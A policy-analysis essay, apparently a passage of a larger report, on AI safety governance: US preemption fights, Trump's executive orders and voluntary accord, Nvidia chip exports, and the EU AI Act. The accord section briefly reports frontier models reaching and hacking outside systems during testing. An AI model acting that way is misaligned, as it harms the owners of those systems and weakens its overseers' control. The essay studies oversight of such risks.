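The funding condition created a problem for conservatives. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who noted that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the broadband money. California and New York could do without it and keep enforcing their laws. The threat of losing the money therefore put the most pressure on Republican states and the least on the states most likely to regulate frontier developers.

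In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The margin probably overstates how firmly senators opposed preemption. Supporters of a provision gain little by voting for it when it is certain to lose, and some senators may have objected only to the ban's length or the lack of federal rules to replace state ones. Still, the industry's allies held the White House and both chambers, and they could not keep the moratorium in a bill their party was determined to pass.

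Supporters next tried to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of that too. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), this led the administration to act without waiting for Congress.

Trump signed the resulting order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, deny those states part of their broadband funding. The order also asked two regulators to look for ways to preempt state laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain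 when state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

Bullock reports that a leaked draft of the order attacked California's SB 53 by name and blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The final order dropped both passages and named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to give false answers. It also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. Those exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, not to the task force or the funding threats.

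Much of the order rested on powers that the agencies may not have. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the FCC can regulate only certain communications companies, and that the Commerce Department probably could not restrict the broadband money by itself, since Cruz had tried to pass a law to do so. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) also doubted that the agencies would find a legal basis for broad preemption, and told businesses to plan to keep complying with state laws.

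Some of the resistance came from the president's own party. LAist reported that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had proposed AI measures himself, wrote before the president signed the order that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress expected the order to work mainly by intimidating states.

Events in Colorado fit that prediction. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 law on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the two suits. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed each federal attempt at preemption, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. A lawsuit can evidently help a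 company even if it never reaches judgment. But Colorado's legislature had amended the 2024 law before, so doubts within the state may have mattered as much as federal pressure.

The order did much less to stop laws on frontier models. New York enacted the rewritten RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. In March the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement under which federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

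### The bargain offered in the House

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal safety rules in exchange for an override of state laws. Their draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but only for three years. States could still have regulated how people used the models.

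Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The draft would also have preempted a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

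Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, though three of its six sponsors were Democrats. Five days after the draft's release, Trahan told reporters that the text could change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

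The sponsors introduced a rewritten bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States would keep their laws on child protection, the use of AI, and what their own agencies buy.

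In return, the bill gave the federal government a power that no state law contains. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 90 days after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could renew the order after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The bill also set its thresholds partly by spending on AI development, so it would have covered well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test misses.

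The narrower override won over some critics. Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June version, now supported the bill. ARI still objected because the new override had no expiry date and developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release. The government could stop the model only if the danger was imminent.

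The FRONTIER Act never reached a full House vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor either. Congress was short of time in an election year, so the delay alone does not show that opponents of preemption had beaten the bill. They were still organising that month, when ARI (2026) joined consumer, child safety and AI safety groups, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for safety standards set by the government and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

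### The three proposals of December 2026

Trahan adopted the idea of a floor in a revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She released a summary of it on 19 November, after Democrats had won control of Congress. Two stronger bills followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

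| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over releases | Can block dangerous models | Must approve each advanced model before release | Can block models that look unacceptably dangerous |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Works through licensing | Yes |
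| Power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Republican sponsor | None; Obernolte is in talks | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the transition plans ask for. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs used in development. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties.

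A federal floor still leaves room for lawsuits, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline might be stricter than the federal one, but its maximum penalty of $3 million might be lower. A developer could then argue that the federal law is more protective overall and should override New York's.

Any of the three proposals that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trump can veto whatever passes, and his December 2025 order committed the administration to seeking a federal law that forbids state rules at odds with its policy. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto. Winning a majority has therefore given opponents of preemption a good chance of blocking a federal ceiling on state rules, but a much smaller chance of enacting a federal floor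 that states could exceed.

### Would one national rule be better?

Supporters of preemption usually start by arguing that a patchwork of state laws is costly. The December order cites 50 different regulatory regimes, which are hardest on start-ups that cannot afford large legal departments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and his co-sponsors likewise wanted to give developers clear national rules.

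States do have a patchwork of AI laws, but counts of state bills make it look larger than it is. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) says that legislators in more than 40 states introduced about 250 bills in 2025 on government use of AI. Most bills never become law, and the White House had proposed letting states regulate their own use of AI.

The conflicts between state laws on frontier safety are so far small. A developer can comply with the laws in California, New York and Illinois by following the strictest rule on each point, which means reporting incidents within the shorter deadline, registering in two states and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. The argument that state laws burden start-ups is also weak here, since the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against laws on everyday uses of AI, such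 as hiring or lending, which can apply to much smaller firms.

A better argument for a single rule applies to laws that states have not yet passed. If one large state banned the release of a model, the developer might have to withhold it from the whole country, particularly if anyone could download the model and carry it across state lines, and voters elsewhere would have had no say. The federal government also has intelligence that states lack, and only it can negotiate an agreement with China. Anyone who wants licensing or a halt should therefore want the federal government to decide eventually.

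But this argument supports a strong federal law, and most of the override attempts offered little or nothing like one. The ten-year moratorium would have blocked enforcement of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 without replacing their safety duties. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. An override that protects less than it preempts resembles the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe.

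The July FRONTIER Act is harder to judge. Its emergency powers went further than anything in the three state laws, so Americans would probably have been better protected on the day it took effect. But states would have lost the chance to require stricter audits or disclosure if Congress failed to keep pace with the technology. A three-year limit on the override would have reduced that risk by forcing Congress to return to the subject, but the sponsors dropped the limit when they narrowed the override.

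### What the failures cost, and what delay was worth

The terms the industry could get from Congress worsened with each round. In 2025 its allies sought ten years without state enforcement and offered no federal safety rules. A year later they could get only a three-year override of state laws on AI development, and it came with audits and daily fines. The July bill limited the override to three subjects and added emergency halts. By December the leading proposals left stronger state laws in force, and one required a licence for every advanced model. If the companies had accepted a national version of SB 53 in 2025, they might have secured a federal limit on how strict state laws could be before these proposals appeared.

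Preemption's repeated failure was probably only one of the causes. The September letter to the Senate pointed to several whistleblowers and a summer of incidents involving AI agents, and the November elections changed who controlled Congress. These events would have strengthened demands for regulation regardless of what happened to the moratorium. Companies also differed on the deal they wanted. Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill in October, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

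The gains from delay are harder to measure. In the 17 months after the Senate vote, Congress imposed no binding safety duties on frontier developers, and safety groups spent time and money defending state laws when they might have pushed for stronger ones. But Congress seldom passes major legislation, so it might well have done nothing even without the push for preemption. The campaign may have produced federal safety bills sooner, since Obernolte and other Republicans had a reason to negotiate over them only while an override was part of the deal.

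The delay will also continue after the argument over preemption ends, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it and Trump signed it in January 2027, most of its limits would not bind developers until July 2028, three years after the Senate rejected the moratorium.

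## Is the White House less open to industry influence than legislatures?

A president can act in days, while Congress may take years, so Aguirre's pause and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both start with presidential action. Two sets of decisions by President Trump test whether a president is also harder for companies to sway. He inherited a binding limit on chip exports to China and loosened it, as Nvidia wanted. He quickly got developers to promise cooperation on the release of dangerous models, but he kept that cooperation voluntary.

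### Nvidia and the chip controls

Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). These controls hold back a rival country without limiting AI development at home, so they are not quite AI restraint. But they reduce a very large company's sales, and a president can loosen them without a vote in Congress.

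Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that exports keep foreign customers dependent on American technology and help pay for research. He also says that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want the United States to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so both men are defending a commercial interest as well as a view of national security.

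Trump moved towards Nvidia's position in stages. After meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025, he said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced line. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and would pay the United States 25% of the proceeds. The payment gave the government a financial interest in further sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions.

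Huang had unusually good access to the president while this policy took shape, and accompanied Trump to China in May 2026. Huang stepped down on 12 November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought Nvidia chips. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Trump said publicly, while Congress was still investigating, that he would like Huang to return. Huang returned to the job before the end of November.

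The most specific evidence of influence concerns the conditions on the H200 sales. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments, and received edits, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, described in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Teter also joined a call with American agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. The Pentagon alleges that China's military backs Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

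Officials often consult a company about draft rules, and it may spot a condition that cannot work. In this case, the buyers whom the conditions were supposed to constrain also had input, through Nvidia, which profits from each sale. The testimony shows how much access Nvidia had, but not that officials accepted any of the edits.

The table separates documented events in the rest of the affair from accusations. It draws on ChinaTechNews and the opening statements in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

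| Subject | Documented or given in testimony | Alleged or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sales | The Commerce Department approved shipments of thousands of chips to Chinese companies | Senator Elizabeth Warren's charge that Huang's friends in the administration stand to profit |
| Conditions on the sales | Nvidia saw them in draft and passed on its customers' views | That officials changed the conditions as a result |
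| Megaspeed | It bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, and American and Singaporean authorities are investigating it | That it smuggled some of them to China |
| The former Megaspeed executive | Huang had a relationship with her that he had not disclosed | US officials' claim that she has links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies |
| Nvidia's compliance | Lawmakers say Huang named Teter as the person in charge, and Teter said it wasn't really him | Warren's charge that Huang repeatedly lied to the public and investors |

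The evidence of capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test. Policy clearly shifted towards what Nvidia wanted, and Nvidia pushed for it. But Trump had other reasons to allow the sales, including a wider bargain with Xi and the 25% payment, and he may have found Huang's argument convincing.

### Congress and the chip sales

Members of Congress in both parties have been much more hostile to the sales than the president has been. In November a House committee made the H200 approvals public. House members questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and Teter for nine and a half the next day. The 253-page record of Huang's interview includes 138 answers of "I do not recall", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

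At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia's Huang put profits ahead of national security. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to testify again in a classified session on 9 December, according to Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026).

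This hostility has not yet produced a law. Congress is considering tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and the two House panels that questioned Huang want an export-control law by the end of the year. The hearings came almost a year after Trump announced the H200 sales, and only after a scandal made the subject hard to ignore. Congress may be less friendly to Nvidia than the White House, but it has been much slower to act, and in the meantime the company could sell under the president's rules.

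The hearings also point to problems a president could face in enforcing Plan A's limits on who may buy chips. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company. If so, telling chipmakers to supply only licensed customers would achieve little without inspectors to check. Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A rule about where chips are shipped would not prevent this.

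### What the June order asks of developers

Trump began 2026 opposed to new rules on AI developers. In the spring the administration became more interested in oversight, partly because Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) says the model helped inspire an executive order on AI safety. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

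Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had raised concerns. Trump then signed an order privately on 2 June.

Accounts differ on how much the order changed during the delay. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the final version scaled back. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says the same of the postponed draft. If they are right, the objection delayed the order by 12 days but changed little in it. Even so, one adviser's reported doubts were enough to stop a finished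 order on the day it was due to be signed.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
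3. The developer and the government together choose some of those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer the government only a week. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, who would normally get it before the public does, so the government could see it earlier than in a review just before public release. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

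The scheme has no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part, and it gives officials no power to delay a release if they find something alarming. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or approval for new models. Aguirre's plan also begins with a request to companies, but the request in Trump's order is smaller, and the order rules out the licensing that Aguirre wants as the next step.

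### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of those three companies and of Google, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Under the accord, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

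On paper, the accord's audit goes further than the one in Illinois's SB 315, because the auditor would assess whether the safety controls work as well as whether the developer had followed its own framework. The accord's audits could also start before 2028. But Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, whereas the accord creates no regulatory requirements and includes no way to enforce its terms. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke its promise would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

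On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The first two layers of the accord depend on a company's own staff finding problems, so they are of little use if executives can ignore what the staff find. The outside auditor and the board committee could help, unless the company chooses people who will go easy on it.

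Trump signed a separate order that day telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order placed no safety duties on developers and defined the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of AI, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) explains.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry and public groups (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). Its senior members give it influence inside the government, but it cannot license or fine developers without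 a basis in existing law, and a later president can dissolve it.

### Does a new model now need approval?

No general rule requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing a model. The June order expressly avoids creating one, and the accord leaves the decision with the companies.

A developer may still hesitate to release a model that worries the government. The halt to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which Kokotajlo mentioned in July, showed that the administration was willing to intervene. Developers also want government contracts, and Nvidia needs export licences, so a request from someone who controls these is not entirely voluntary. Lawfare titled its analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call", a fair description because a company's freedom to release a model may depend on who calls whom.

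This leaves three ways to read the turn towards oversight. The most favourable is that Trump achieved real restraint faster than a statute could. He did act quickly. In a single meeting he got six rival companies to promise outside audits, while the FRONTIER Act never reached a House vote in the summer. Government testers may also find dangers that a developer missed. But neither the order nor the accord sets a binding limit on developers.

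The second reading, that Washington agreed to let the industry regulate itself, best fits the documents and the officials' statements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. However, Amodei called the accord only "a start", and its text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

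Critics can also argue that these measures give a president discretion to favour friends and punish opponents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The administration halted a model from Anthropic, a company it had fought for months. That contrast doesn't prove favouritism, because Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, and Trump did include Amodei in the accord. Comparing how officials treat equally capable models from different companies would help settle the question, but outsiders will find that hard to do because the NSA's tests are classified.

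Public concern could explain why the president acted, even without industry pressure. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms. Voters' concern probably helped bring the companies to the White House, but the companies' preferences are easier to see in the mild terms they signed.

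### Fewer obstacles, but less permanence

An executive measure skips the many stages at which opponents can stop a bill, so the money and staff that companies devote to Congress matter less, and a personal relationship with the president matters far more. Few companies are as well placed as Nvidia to have such a relationship.

In the fights over SB 1047, the RAISE Act and preemption, the executive was consistently closer to the industry's position than the legislature. Illinois, where Governor Pritzker signed the strictest of the state laws, is an exception. Legislators may also vote more freely for strict bills when they expect a governor to soften them. Even so, these cases give no reason to think that executives resist industry better than legislatures do.

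The obstacles that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a president will lift a limit imposed by executive order. The limit would then have about a 20% chance of lasting the ten years that Plan A needs, and a 4% chance of lasting the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*. If Congress had to vote to lift it, and this cut the yearly risk to 3%, the chances would be about 74% and 54%. These percentages are illustrative, and officials can weaken a law without repealing it, as case-by-case licensing of chip exports shows.

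An executive order is therefore best suited to an emergency, when waiting for Congress would be more dangerous than relying on one person. A president could pause a dangerous training run, if the law allowed it, and ask Congress for a statute while voters still remembered the danger. The pause would be vulnerable to lobbying until that statute passed, because a company that wanted it lifted would have only one person to persuade.

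## Did industry pressure weaken the EU AI Act?

The European Union has a binding statute on advanced AI, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. American advocates of restraint have failed to get one from Congress. Industry pressure probably weakened the Act, mostly by delaying and narrowing the rules on risky uses of AI. The duties on developers of the most capable models have survived largely intact, and the EU gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

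### What the Act requires

Part of the Act covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used where mistakes can badly hurt people, such as in hiring, lending and policing, or as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices. Companies that make these systems must manage the risks, keep records and let humans oversee them.

Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

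The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales for breaking these rules. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it, which none of the American state laws allows regulators to do.

### The negotiations of 2023

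The Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models. When lawmakers considered adding some, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the burden should fall mainly on businesses that use a model in risky ways. OpenAI told officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took the remark back within days.

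Parliament still voted the next month for binding duties on all such models. A more serious threat came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against the rules.

The three governments lost on the main point, because the deal reached that December kept binding duties. But it required only developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, whereas Parliament had wanted to require this of all model developers. The change probably spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha from these duties at the time. It also had a reasonable justification, since the largest models were the most likely to have dangerous abilities.

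Lobbying alone may not explain the three governments' position. A government that wants a national AI champion has a reason to protect one even if the company never asks, which gives the company a form of structural power. In February 2024, soon after the deal, Mistral, which had benefited from an argument about European independence, announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment.

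### The code of practice

The Act left the details of the duties on providers of general-purpose models to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners.

Early drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the largest models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. The final code kept four risks compulsory: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of human control over AI; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Industry groups had complained that the drafts were too burdensome, so the shorter list was partly what they wanted. But the risks that matter most to transition plans stayed compulsory, and the final code also generally expects developers to bring in outside evaluators.

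OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. Signing is a convenient way for a developer to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which later amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act.

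### From a refused pause to the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the rules on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused. On 29 October, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that the Commission was still not considering a pause. Three weeks later, the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

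The digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that want tighter limits on lobbying, calculated these totals by adding up the budgets that companies and associations declare in the EU's transparency register. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that Meta declared more than €10 million in 2026, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

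The groups also counted 146 meetings between large technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025, and 232 with members of Parliament, or about three per working day in total (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*). *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (MLex, 2025) reports that AI was the subject the companies lobbied on most.

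These figures show access and effort, but they are only a rough guide to pressure on the AI Act. Like the American totals, the budgets cover many subjects besides AI. Companies also declare the sums themselves. LobbyControl found at least 16 large entries in the register that looked implausibly high, and it suspected other companies of declaring too little.

While drafting the Omnibus, the Commission held five workshops, called "reality checks", to hear how its digital rules worked in practice. By LobbyControl's count, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organisations. Businesses could tell officials what the rules cost, but hardly anyone was there to explain how delaying the rules could harm people, such as job applicants whom a hiring system wrongly rejects.

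### What the EU agreed in 2026

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in early May 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
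| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
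| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The chief executives had asked for a two-year delay on everything. They got 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, 12 months for AI in products, and no delay for general-purpose models.

The delay will still have an effect after the rules start to apply, because it gives companies more time to market systems that will be exempt. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for use by public authorities. A company that sells hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version after the deadline without meeting the requirements.

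The Omnibus also narrowed the rules. It defined "safety component" more tightly, so fewer products count as high-risk. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is good enough. Machinery with built-in AI will mostly follow the EU's law on machine safety instead of the AI Act.

The machinery change is the clearest match between what an industry asked for and what it got. The German machine builders' association VDMA had demanded that lawmakers move machinery from part A to part B of an annex to the Act, and the final text does so. Products in part A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while those in part B follow their own sector's safety laws. Siemens and ASML had also called for machinery to be excluded, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

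Even this victory for industry was limited, because the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028, which could leave protection much the same. Industry had wanted more, and national governments for a time opposed conceding even this much. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that in late April the Council rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, which set it against Parliament.

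Talks then broke down after 12 hours, although both sides had already agreed on the new dates, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Without a deal, the original August deadline would have stood. The postponement had been nearly certain but was now at risk, so governments that wanted it had a reason to concede on machinery, and anyone seeking further cuts gained leverage.

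### Was it lobbying?

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. These standards tell companies how to meet a general requirement, such as which tests count as proof that a system is accurate enough. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a review of the deal by the law firm A&O Shearman, many people thought the August 2026 date was unrealistic when the Commission proposed moving it. Several countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Some delay would have been defensible even if no company had asked for it.

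Late guidance does not always delay the rules it supports. The code of practice came out more than two months late, only three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, but the Commission did not postpone them. Late standards also cannot explain why lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component or moved machinery to another law. And companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, so an industry can benefit when its own staff work slowly, even if no one does so on purpose.

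Worry about competitiveness explains more of the changes. In a September 2024 report for the European Commission on Europe's weak economic growth, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, named the AI Act among the rules holding companies back. The Commission gave competitiveness and lighter burdens as aims of the Omnibus. Less than two weeks after the Draghi report, Meta organised an open letter under the slogan "EU needs AI". LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were its close partners. The order of events suggests that Meta was exploiting a change in political mood that it had not created.

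The American government also applied pressure. President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, and Joel Kaplan, a Meta lobbyist, said in February 2025 that the company would ask for Trump's help when it felt the EU was discriminating against it. This pressure was therefore partly another route for industry influence. But it does not explain the Omnibus well, because the EU left alone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. The most specific concession went to makers of industrial machines, many of them European.

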